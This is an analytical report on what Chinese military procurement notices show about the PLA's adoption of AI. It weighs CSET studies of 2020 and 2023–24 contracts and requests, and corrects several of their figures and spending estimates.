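# What procurement records show about the Chinese military's adoption of AI

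## How the Chinese military buys AI, and what its public notices can show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, buys some of its equipment and software by posting notices online for companies to answer. Some of those notices concern artificial intelligence. Researchers, chiefly at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), have collected thousands of them to find out which AI the PLA wants, who sells it and what it is for.

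The notices bear on where China expects its military advantage to come from. One possibility is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Another is the wide use across the force of many narrow AI systems, each built for one bounded task, such as recognising ships in satellite images.

Betting on AGI and betting on narrow systems should produce different patterns of purchasing. A military betting on AGI would make a few very large purchases, such as computing clusters, the training of general-purpose models, and long contracts with the few laboratories able to do the work. Or it might buy very little for now and wait for civilian laboratories to develop AGI. A military that favoured narrow systems would sign many contracts, mostly small, across many units and suppliers, each for a recognisable job. It would also pay for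 what makes such systems usable, like sensors, data, maintenance and integration with old equipment. The patterns can overlap, since a unit may buy a general-purpose model for a narrow job, and a government can pursue both approaches at once. One pattern may also follow the other. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a US congressional commission, expected AI to bring the PLA mostly incremental and narrow changes at first, and possibly "revolutionary and general" ones later.

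### Intelligentization

Chinese leaders describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization means fielding modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization means linking them through networks. Intelligentization, the current ambition, means building AI and other emerging technologies into the whole force. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), the first large CSET study of the notices, dates the push for mechanization to the 1980s and for informatization to the 1990s, and traces the first official mention of intelligentization to China's 2015 defense white paper.

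The stages overlap a good deal. In 2020 the PLA announced that it had "basically achieved" mechanization, and that same year China's leaders set a goal of advancing all three stages together by 2027. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite the China specialist Dean Cheng, who observed that some units already flew a variety of drones while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns. The PLA is therefore buying AI for a force whose equipment varies widely from unit to unit.

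In the last stage, the PLA aims to gather vast amounts of data and analyse it with AI so that commanders can decide faster and strike more accurately, according to Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). This aim rests on a theory of how to beat the United States. American forces draw much of their power from the networks that connect them, and Stokes explains that PLA planners see those connections (satellite links, communications, supply systems) as weak points. Finding and hitting them during a battle would require processing information faster than people can. Most of the tasks involved, such as detecting a ship or matching a radar track to a satellite image, are bounded, so the doctrine does not by itself require AGI, though a more general system might be better at combining them. The ambition is still current. A US congressional commission's annual report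 of November 2026 described advanced chips as critical to China's push for "intelligentised warfare", according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

### The buyers, and military-civil fusion

Several kinds of institution buy under the PLA's name. The service branches in 2020 were the Ground Force, Navy, Air Force, Rocket Force and Strategic Support Force (which handled space, cyber and information warfare). Military academies and research institutes, such as the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), also buy under the PLA's name. So do the state-owned defense enterprises, the large companies that have traditionally supplied China's weapons. CSET explains in the notes to *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* that official records treat these companies as extensions of the PLA, so a "PLA contract" in the 2020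 data may be for parts bought by a rocket manufacturer. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted 18,354 public equipment contracts for that year, of which the service branches awarded only 3,726.

The state companies have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization needs, and much of China's AI talent works elsewhere. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernization. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defense companies to make civilian goods to help the wider economy. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007. Under Xi Jinping it has become central to defense policy, and the emphasis is now on the civilian economy helping the PLA. Beijing hopes to obtain civilian technology and to force some competition on an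 inefficient defense industry, partly by making it easier for outsiders to bid for military contracts. The reforms have had mixed success. Chinese officials now use the phrase less in public, but McFaul and colleagues judge that the goals have not changed.

### One purchase, from requirement to fielding

In September 2020, a PLA procurement database carried a notice for "battalion and company command decision-making model and human-machine teaming software". 4Paradigm, a Beijing company that sells machine-learning software to businesses, won the contract. Fedasiuk and colleagues discuss it as an example of a decision support system, which gathers and analyses information and suggests options to a commander. Few public AI purchases are more military than this one, so it is a good test of how much a notice can establish.

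A purchase begins with a requirement, in which the buyer states what it lacks. In July 2025, NUDT published one for a software development project, *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示* (2025). The university wanted a teaching platform, a shared store of teaching resources and an "intelligent" system for collecting and analysing data. Everything had to run on Chinese hardware and software. The university would own the source code and could change the data requirements during the project. It would give its detailed coding standards only to the winner, after the winner had signed a confidentiality agreement. A document like this is good evidence of demand and of some of the buyer's worries, such as dependence on foreign technology. It doesn't show whether any supplier can meet the demand, and the word "intelligent" doesn't establish that the product contains AI in any meaningful sense. Fedasiuk and colleagues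 found the label on nearly all the vehicle contracts in their 2020 sample and could not tell what machine learning, if any, the vehicles used.

Next, the buyer invites offers through a bid solicitation or request for proposal (RFP). This is stronger evidence of intent than a requirement alone, because the buyer is now asking companies to spend time on bids, but it doesn't show that the buyer has the product. For example, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) reports that the military wanted to buy the DeepSeek language model, which a July 2026 notice specified for a training range, but that US congressional investigators identified no live operation that used it.

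Companies then bid. Outsiders see this stage mainly through the award notice, which typically ranks two or three candidates and marks the winner "number one". Sometimes the buyer picks a single supplier without a contest. An award notice can list the buyer, the end user, the supplier, the price and a deadline for rival firms to protest, but it often leaves some of these out. Of the 343 AI-related awards in CSET's 2020 data, 331 name a supplier, 232 name an end user and 205 give a price. In some, the PLA has replaced words with a row of Xs. The PLA also publishes notices that modify or annul earlier ones, so an award may not be final.

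Two accounts of the 4Paradigm award name different buyers. Fedasiuk and colleagues name the Ground Force. *Biden administration concerned about U.S. investments in Chinese tech companies* (2021), a Washington Post story that ran in the Bowling Green Daily News, names the PLA Armored Forces Academy, a school for soldiers who drive tanks. Both can be right, because CSET's data lists the large organization behind a purchase separately from the unit that will use the product. The difference matters because command software for the Ground Force sounds like something on its way to combat units, while the same software for a school may be for research or teaching.

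4Paradigm never announced the contract. A spokesperson told the Post that the company's products were "designed and intended only for civilian uses" and that it did not hold the licences required to supply the military. When asked whether the company denied that the contract existed, the spokesperson had nothing to add. James Mulvenon, a PLA specialist at a defense contractor, said he had known Chinese companies to sell to the PLA without the licence. The notice is strong evidence that the academy chose 4Paradigm, since a buyer has little reason to invent a winner, but weaker evidence that the company delivered anything.

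The supplier then delivers the equipment, and the PLA tests it and decides whether to accept it. Fedasiuk and colleagues write only that awards represent equipment the PLA "ostensibly received". Chinese leaders have evidently worried about this stage. Chan reported in the South China Morning Post that rules from early 2022 gave the PLA the final decision in testing and assessing new weapons. In March of that year, Xi signed further rules on supervising procurement contracts. A Chinese commentator explained in Army Recognition that supervision was necessary to make sure suppliers deliver what the contract specifies and to rule out corruption. These rules suggest that some earlier contracts had gone wrong, though how many is unknown.

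The last step is fielding, or putting a system into regular use in military units, which the purchasing record does not show. Stokes testified in 2024 that public information about the PLA fielding specific AI systems "remains sparse", and software is especially hard to track because satellites cannot photograph it. Mulvenon thought that 4Paradigm's product could become part of the PLA's battlefield network as the academy did its research, but the evidence does not establish that it did. The same notice might have led to a classroom trial, a failed prototype or a system that every armored battalion now uses.

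### Why the PLA publishes, and what it leaves out

The Chinese military is secretive, but it publishes purchases partly to curb corruption and partly to encourage competition. When the PLA launched a procurement website in 2005, it promised "integrity, fairness and openness" and let visitors lodge complaints online, according to Lewis in *PLA Procurement Website* (2005). A second site, for weapons and equipment, opened in January 2015. Its stated aims were to integrate military and civilian industry and break down barriers in procurement, according to DefenseMirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (2015). In 2016 the military used this site to publish research projects for the first time, listing more than 800 with funding of 3.7 billion yuan (about $557 million), as People's Daily Online reported in *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016).

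The 2015 site restricted access from the start, with different levels for visitors, registered users and certified users, China Daily reported in *PLA launches website for military equipment procurement* (2015). But a buyer that wants offers from unfamiliar companies has to tell them what it needs. Probasco and colleagues think this explains why the RFPs of 2023 and 2024 are so explicit about sensitive capabilities.

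The same motives skew the sample. The 2020 database that Fedasiuk and colleagues used listed 66,207 records, about a quarter of them classified as confidential or secret. The proportion varied a great deal with the type of notice:

| Type of notice, April–November 2020 | Public | Confidential | Secret | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 2,705 | 2,509 | 406 | 48% |
| Bid solicitation | 7,508 | 2,767 | 416 | 70% |
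| Award after bidding | 15,028 | 1,855 | 356 | 87% |
| Award to a single supplier | 3,545 | 272 | 30 | 92% |

More than half of the requirements were classified, compared with roughly one in eight competitive awards. The PLA was evidently more willing to reveal that it had bought a component than to explain what it lacked. The table covers only purchases that reached the database. The largest public AI contract with a stated price was about $3 million, and Fedasiuk and colleagues infer that the PLA keeps its major programmes secret or handles them elsewhere. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals.

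Some projects also disappear from public notices because they succeed. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract may win follow-on work by invitation or without competition, in contracts that the PLA does not publish. A promising prototype could therefore look just like an abandoned one in the public record. Because public notices exist partly to attract newcomers, a count of public awards may well exaggerate newcomers' share of the PLA's AI work.

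Access has also become harder. The database behind the 2020 study went offline in 2021 without explanation. CSET has released the 343 AI-related award notices it identified from 2020, so other researchers can check the coding. The RFPs from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online. Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual RFPs because the documents are sensitive, but they invite readers to contact them.

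Public notices are more likely to reveal narrow AI projects than a military programme to build AGI. The procurement websites were meant for small, bounded projects open to new bidders. An AGI programme would be expensive, sensitive and limited to a few participants, so it would be among the projects least likely to appear there. The public record would therefore be full of narrow AI if China were betting only on narrow AI, and would look roughly the same if China were also pursuing AGI in secret. The notices can show in some detail that the PLA is pursuing narrow systems, but the absence of AGI projects from them is much weaker evidence that no such projects exist.

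## The 2020 contracts, and the obstacles Chinese officers described

The 2020 notices are useful for checking how researchers draw claims about Chinese military AI from procurement records, because CSET published both its method and the contracts it counted. But the PLA issued the notices before large language models, the general-purpose AI models trained on text, came into wide use, so they show what it bought when nearly all usable AI was narrow.

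### From 66,207 records to 343 contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues kept only the 21,086 contract awards from the 66,207 records in their 2020 database. Of these, 18,354 were public. (The study's breakdown by type of award adds up to 18,573, an unexplained difference.) The purchases ranged from toilet seats to finished combat drones.

The researchers then searched the names of the public contracts for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm", "prediction" and "learning". They found 523 matches and removed 180 that had no clear link to AI, such as "intelligent welding systems" and contracts for military education that matched "learning". That left 343 AI contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards. The share was 5% for the five service branches (188 of 3,726 contracts) and about 1% for all other buyers together. Those other buyers included the largest single buyer, the China Aerospace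 Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned company that builds rockets and satellites, which awarded 82 of the AI contracts.

A search of contract names misses AI systems whose names don't suggest AI. But the definition of AI was also very broad, which inflates the count. It included off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" power distribution and automatic weather monitoring. Fedasiuk and colleagues list a "smart pressurizer" and automatic switches for optical fibre lines among their examples of AI for electronic warfare. Such switches usually move traffic to a backup line when the signal drops, which doesn't require machine learning. The 1.9% is best read as the share for AI and advanced automation together.

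Sorting the contracts by use also took a good deal of judgment. The authors checked their labels with Elicit, a research assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They gave it some of their labels as examples and had it label the contracts, and its labels matched theirs in 50% of cases. One author then reviewed the mismatches, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, and the match rate rose to 62%. The author had seen Elicit's labels before revising, so the higher figure isn't independent confirmation. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models and probably caused some of the mismatches. But the categories also overlap (a drone that jams radar is both a vehicle and an electronic weapon), so small differences between them shouldn't carry much weight.

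### What the PLA bought

| Use | Contracts | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
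| Other (the remainder) | 41 | 12% |

Most of the vehicles were aircraft. The Ground Force's most expensive AI contract, at $890,000, was for developing a drone swarm. It also spent $160,000 on a "microwave reconnaissance jamming drone" and $275,000 on a networked "intelligent packaging system" for bullets. For intelligence work, the Strategic Support Force ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech, which advertised software that translated foreign speech into Chinese with 80% accuracy. The Navy's aviation university hired Harbin Engineering University to build a deep-learning system for detecting targets at sea.

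These contracts all cover limited tasks at modest prices, as one would expect from a military buying narrow AI. But the military could have bought little else in 2020, when hardly any general-purpose AI was available.

Command and control accounts for only 15 contracts, even though Chinese strategists expect AI to transform battlefield decisions. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are probably classified. The few public projects described in enough detail to judge seemed designed to support human decisions rather than replace them.

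The study states in its conclusion that "a plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts concern information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but in its own count that category ranks fourth, at 8%, far behind vehicles. The slip matters because one of the study's main arguments is that the PLA is buying AI to jam and blind American networks. The military textbooks the study quotes support this argument, and the jamming drone fits it, but the number of contracts doesn't show that attacking those networks was the PLA's leading priority.

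### Small firms, and a misplaced percentage

The contracts with a named supplier went to 273 different suppliers. Most won a single contract and none won more than four. Fedasiuk and colleagues looked up each supplier's website, job advertisements and ownership records, and classified 166 as private companies. About a quarter of the suppliers were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises and 9% were universities. Of the private companies, 108 were founded in 2010 or later, including 63 in 2015 or later. Most had fewer than 50 employees.

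The authors credit military-civil fusion with improving the PLA's access to firms like these. But their contracts cover only one year, so they can't show whether access improved, and public notices probably overstate the newcomers' share. McFaul and colleagues later studied the question using more recent contracts.

Private companies made up 61% of the AI suppliers (166 of 273). The study also misreports this figure as their share of the contracts, and Lee (2023), in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, a survey of Chinese defense AI, repeats the mistake. If each contract had one supplier, the study's list of the suppliers with the most contracts implies that private companies won between 51% and 63% of the contracts that name a supplier, which is still a majority. Their share of the money is unknown.

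Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8%, appeared on the three US lists that restrict trade with or investment in particular Chinese companies. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* mistakenly reported that just 22 were *not* under restrictions. Companies not on the lists still could not freely buy American technology for the PLA, because by default US officials refuse licences for sensitive exports to known military users. But this rule depends on knowing who the user is. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was on none of the lists, won a contract in August 2020 to supply CASC with intelligent sensor equipment. A business directory described it as mainly a seller of imported instruments, including American ones.

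### How $49 million became $1.6 billion

The 205 AI contracts with a stated price totaled $49 million, an average of about $240,000 each. (An endnote converts the total to 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too much.) Yet CSET concluded that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment.

The larger figure comes from a separate calculation based on the defense budget, not on contract prices. China's official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year for which Fedasiuk and colleagues had detailed data, equipment took 41% of the budget. If that share still held, the PLA would have had about $86 billion for equipment. AI made up 1.9% of public contracts, and the same share of the equipment budget is $1.6 billion.

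The weak step is treating a share of contracts as a share of money. The two are equal only if the average AI contract is as large as the average non-AI contract. The cheapest AI purchase in the data, a $1,300 alarm system, counts as one contract, just as a warship would. Much of the $86 billion presumably goes on ships, aircraft and missiles, which the public notices barely cover.

If the contracts without a stated price were worth as much on average as those with one, all 343 would total roughly $82 million over eight months, or a little over $120 million a year. More than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion would then have to come from purchases that nobody outside the PLA has seen.

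The result also depends heavily on which share goes into the calculation:

| Assumption | Estimated annual spending |
|---|---|
| As published: 1.9% of $86 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Service branches' 5% applied to the whole PLA | $4.3 billion |
| Vehicles left out of the AI contracts (1.2%) | $1.0 billion |
| Equipment at 37.19% of the budget | $1.5 billion |

The last row uses a figure that, as Lee points out, China reported to the United Nations for 2020.

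The contracts establish a floor of $49 million in AI spending over eight months. Fedasiuk and colleagues call their $1.6 billion estimate a floor because secret programmes and research would add to it. Real spending may be higher than that, but $1.6 billion is a floor only if AI's share of the money is at least as large as its share of the contracts, which the data don't establish.

Fedasiuk and colleagues took their ceiling, $2.7 billion for defense-related AI research in 2018, from Acharya and Arnold's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019). Acharya and Arnold had only "low to moderate confidence" in their overall estimate of public AI research spending, and the gaps in their data were especially serious for defense, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. The figure also can't be a ceiling on total spending,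 because it covers only research, which Fedasiuk and colleagues treat as additional to the equipment purchases behind their $1.6 billion.

### Was China matching American spending?

CSET's summary describes PLA investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". Fedasiuk (2021) wrote in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, an article for a defense news site, that both countries were investing "about the same amount".

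The study estimates that the United States spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese estimate of $1.6 billion already includes unmanned systems, which make up over a third of the contracts behind it. With unmanned systems included for both countries, the range is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion for the United States and $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion for China. Without them, the Chinese estimate falls to about $1 billion, close to the American figure for AI alone. The claim of parity therefore holds only if unmanned systems are excluded, and only if one accepts using contracts to estimate spending.

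The American figures are also uncertain. Peltier's *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (2020) used machine learning to sort more than 10,000 research programmes in the Pentagon's budget by their descriptions. It estimated AI funding at $1.36 billion in 2020 and $1.98 billion in 2021. The Pentagon's figure for 2021 was $841 million, and Peltier concluded that his model was counting some programmes that were not AI. The lower American figures seem to come from *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), which cites a budget request for 2021, not 2020, of $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy.

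Konaev and colleagues, including Fedasiuk, also searched the descriptions of US military research projects for AI keywords, much as CSET searched the Chinese contracts. They estimated AI spending at $5.9 billion to $11.6 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, or roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year, depending on how they added up the costs. Keyword searches catch irrelevant projects in both countries, but this method comes closest to comparing like with like, and its estimate of American spending is well above the range that CSET used for its comparison.

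Other problems skew the comparison in different directions. Konaev and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the AI research money also counted as autonomy research, so adding the two categories may count some projects twice. Peltier's figures cover only research and development, so they leave out purchases of finished drones, which the Chinese count includes. A given sum also buys more in China than in the United States.

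MIT Technology Review inferred from CSET's 2019 estimate that the United States might be outspending China on defense AI, while the South China Morning Post's headline about CSET's work two years later suggested a Chinese edge. The numbers are too rough to rank the two countries with confidence, but if they favour either, it is the United States.

### What Chinese authors described as holding the PLA back

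Fedasiuk noticed that none of the 2020 contracts focused on building resilient networks or secure datasets. That would be a serious weakness in a force that plans to attack American networks and datasets. But the search would tend to miss such purchases, since a contract for network equipment or a database needn't have "intelligent" or "algorithm" in its name, and the PLA has reason to keep its network defenses secret.

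*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), another CSET study, examines the problem through Chinese journal articles. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms for weapons, nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, read 130 relevant articles in full, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. These articles reflect the views of Chinese defense researchers more than those of serving commanders. Only 20 of the 59 came from people affiliated with the PLA, many of whom worked at its universities. Another 16 came from the defense industry and 12 from civilian universities, and the rest mostly gave no affiliation.

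Data was a common complaint. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data still existed on paper and that units seldom digitized it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train AI on. Exercises produce some data, but several authors doubted they were intense enough to resemble a real war. Even battle data might be hard to use, because deception and confusion make it difficult to label correctly. A model trained on such data may do well in an exercise but fail in combat.

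The authors also worried about transmitting data. Drones produce large amounts of video, and military links often lacked the capacity to send it for analysis in real time. An enemy could jam the links to drones, and underwater vehicles could barely communicate over long distances. Some authors feared that an attacker could enter a network unnoticed and corrupt training data. Sensors were another weak point. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry association wrote that China made many kinds of sensor but that their quality was well below that of the best foreign ones.

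Connecting all this equipment requires common standards, and several authors thought the PLA's were inadequate. One article described systems being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Without shared standards for data, algorithms and communications, a drone from one supplier may not work with a command system from another. This would be a particular problem for a military that buys from hundreds of small companies, though Bresnick's sources don't make that connection.

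Testing was difficult for similar reasons. No one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Some authors wanted each component tested alone and then within the larger system, since a drone that flies well by itself may behave differently in a swarm.

All of these problems contributed to a lack of trust. Authors worried that commanders would not follow a recommendation that no one could explain, or would follow a bad one too readily. They feared that unreliable systems might hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake. The search terms probably made the fear of war look more common than it was, because most of them concerned nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and authors who write about those subjects tend to discuss escalation.

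Some authors also described existing AI as "weak", meaning it suited specific tasks with clear boundaries but could not handle abstract concepts or reason for itself. They saw this as a limit on intelligentized warfare, at least in the short term, and ideally wanted more than the narrow AI then available. AI has become far more general since they wrote, so their view of its abilities is out of date. Their complaints about paper records and weak radio links depend much less on how good the models are.

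It is hard to say how closely the articles match conditions inside the PLA. Outside researchers may not know about its best systems, and insiders may not be free to discuss them. Censorship probably removes some criticism, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to improve something as a sign that it was deficient. That is reasonable, but some of these recommendations will be routine advice. Authors may also have reasons to exaggerate. The sensor association's vice chairman, for example, was arguing for the government to fund companies in his industry. Bresnick doesn't count how many articles raised each obstacle, so the study can't show which ones mattered most. Many of the obstacles also affect the US military, so they don't by themselves show that China was behind, although most of the authors believed it was.

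The 2020 contracts give some support to the complaint about data. The Navy's submarine academy bought ship-tracking data in bulk from a commercial company that summer, and another PLA contract was for a database of typical targets at sea, to go with a deep-learning recognition system. At least some units were evidently short of data and paying outsiders to supply it. The contracts don't show whether the data was good enough or whether it reached the units that needed it.

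## The 2023 and 2024 records: who sold and what was requested

To find out who sells AI to the PLA, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices published in 2023 and 2024. McFaul, Bresnick and Emelia Probasco then studied RFPs from those years, which describe what the PLA wanted in far more detail than award notices do.

### How CSET selected the awards

McFaul and colleagues began with a long list of Chinese terms, from "neural network" to "swarm", and classified each matching notice in two ways. They looked for further keywords in the project's title, and they had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, check the notice against a written definition of AI-related purchases. They accepted the classification when both methods agreed and had a person decide the rest.

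A fairly ordinary database project could pass both tests and be wrongly counted as AI-related. The title keywords include "data", "server" and "analysis", and the definition covers anything that "may involve" AI, hardware that may support it, and the collection or processing of data. The researchers checked some of the model's work by hand and describe it as accurate, but they give no error rate.

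The notices name 3,789 organizations that bid. Of these, 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more. McFaul and colleagues looked up only the 338 repeat winners and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

The nontraditional vendor category is broad and includes firms with links to established companies or the state. The most successful of these vendors, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for decision support. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek gave up its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded another nontraditional vendor, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, and two regional governments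 invested heavily in it. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

### Where the money went

The 2,090 notices that list prices total $535.5 million. The table breaks this sum down by type of winner. Most of the figures come from McFaul and colleagues. Those marked "about" and the last row are calculated from their totals.

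| Winner | Organizations | Contracts | Stated value | Average priced contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Single-contract winners (not sorted) | 1,222 | about 1,200 | $148.4 million | about $164,000 |

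Among the repeat winners, state companies won about a quarter of the contracts but 63% of the money. More than half of their total, $132.9 million, went to research institutes they run. One of these, the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use large amounts of data. That contract is larger than any AI contract in the 2020 records.

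The last row makes the state companies' lead less certain. The 1,222 organizations that won only one contract received more money in total than the nontraditional vendors did, and nobody has sorted them by ownership. If all were nontraditional vendors, that group's total would rise to about $249 million, slightly more than the state companies'. Some are surely universities or state firms, so state companies probably lead across the whole dataset, but by less than the figures for repeat winners suggest. On average, these one-off contracts are close in size to those of the nontraditional vendors and universities, and far smaller than those of the state companies.

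### Did newcomers compete on equal terms?

Nontraditional vendors won 764 (61%) of the 1,254 contracts that the notices record them bidding on. Research institutions also won 61% of theirs, and state companies won 63%. McFaul and colleagues argue that these similar rates challenge the idea that state companies face little competition, at least for contracts like these.

The success rates support only weak conclusions because each notice names at most the three most competitive bidders. If eight firms compete, five of the losers go unrecorded. This inflates everyone's success rate, especially that of whichever group tends to finish fourth or worse. McFaul and colleagues warn that the bid data is incomplete for this reason.

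A bigger problem is that the calculation includes only organizations that had won at least twice. It leaves out the 1,222 bidders that won once and the 2,229 that never won. A small company that bid ten times and won once would therefore not count against the nontraditional vendors. If most of the unsuccessful bidders were small private firms, which is quite possible, nontraditional vendors did much worse than state companies overall. The groups may also have been bidding for different work, since the average contract won by state companies was more than four times as large.

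### Why the two studies seem to disagree about private firms

McFaul and colleagues conclude that state companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still lead AI procurement. This conflicts less than it appears to with Fedasiuk and colleagues' earlier finding that most suppliers in 2020 were private.

Firms outside the state sector were the most numerous in both studies. Private companies made up 61% of all suppliers in 2020, and nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the repeat winners in 2023 and 2024. (The 61% matches the later bid success rate only by coincidence.) State companies received the most money, though the 2021 study did not break spending down by ownership. They also lead the ranking of individual organizations, where 11 of the top 15 were state companies or defense-linked research institutions.

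The ranking depends on how one counts subsidiaries. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state company. McFaul and colleagues credited it with contracts won by any of its dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Its 54th Research Institute won only seven and the Nanjing institute five, so neither would rank near iFlytek Digital on its own. In the 2020 data, which counted subsidiaries separately, no supplier won more than four contracts. Grouping subsidiaries gives a better idea of who controls the work but hides how many different suppliers the PLA deals with.

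The two samples also differ in who was buying. State companies, above all CASC, placed many of the 2020 contracts. When CASC bought a sensor from a private firm, the sale counted towards the private share. In the later data, the PLA was the buyer in most cases, and CASC was among the leading sellers. This change would make state companies look more important as suppliers even if the industry had not changed.

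It is hard to say whether military-civil fusion has opened the market. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them from 2015 to 2017, when Beijing was encouraging civilian firms to enter defense. China's technology industry was also booming in those years. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible, but they conclude that newcomers are "playing a larger role". It is hard to establish what period they are comparing against, because they have no earlier figures collected in the same way.

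### Did purchases grow?

McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is an increase of 20%, though they report 16%. They may have divided the increase by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one, which gives 16.8%. The stated value of the awards grew more slowly, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, an increase they correctly report as 12.5%.

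The comparison covers only these eight months because a set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing. Even with that gap, notices from January to April of both years account for $189.5 million, over a third of the total. A single comparison of two partial years also can't distinguish more buying from more publishing of notices, or from more frequent use of "intelligent" in project names.

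Public AI contracts came to about $6 million a month in 2020 and $22 million a month in 2023 and 2024. These totals are not directly comparable, because the later study searched for many more terms, counted data processing and virtual reality as AI-related, and covered a different mix of buyers. Searching the newer titles for the 14 terms used on the 2020 contracts would give a fairer comparison. The average priced contract was worth about $256,000, barely more than in 2020, so the PLA's individual public AI purchases evidently remained small, whether or not their number grew.

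### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and colleagues used the same method to identify more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs. They had a language model translate them, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese when analysing the relevant ones. Their study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and mostly leaves out robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites, chips and training, which they planned to cover later. Vehicles were the largest category of AI contract in 2020, so the study describes only part of the PLA's demand for AI.

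Many of the requests were for decision support. One was for software that would sort events by time, place and circumstances and predict "the future direction of such events". Others were for tools that would draw on news, social media and business data to anticipate unrest or political tension. A tactical request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think such tools appeal to the PLA partly because its leaders distrust the judgment of its officers. That motive is plausible, but an officer too inexperienced to make a decision may also fail to notice when the software is wrong.

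Most targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking people or objects, and a few concerned assessing damage after a strike. One was for a way to recognise camouflaged people, and another was for algorithms to measure structural damage from panoramic drone images. These are narrow tasks, and armed forces elsewhere use AI for similar ones.

The undersea requests reflect a Chinese worry that American submarines are harder to detect than China's own. Layers of water at different temperatures bend the sound that sonar relies on, so a navy that can predict those layers has a better chance of finding a submarine. One request was for a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that would use satellite measurements of the sea's height and temperature. Others were for AI to recognise underwater targets by sound or to help torpedoes home in on them. Some requests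 did not mention AI, but Probasco and colleagues included them because the data could support it later. The same data is also useful for fishing and weather forecasting.

The PLA requested algorithms that would let satellites in low orbits detect satellites in higher ones. It also requested ways to predict what a satellite carries and what it can do. The evidence here is thinner because the space targeting requests were short, and Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean an object under observation. They included the doubtful cases, which is reasonable in a survey of what the PLA might be pursuing but makes the requests weak evidence of plans to attack satellites.

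The deepfake requests are much harder to interpret as harmless. One described an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". Users could search the library, put its faces and heads onto people in other videos, and generate artificial scenes with sound. Another request, for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, suggests that the intended audience is not always foreign. The PLA also wanted to detect deepfakes, and one request was for a module with four detection models and three datasets to test them on.

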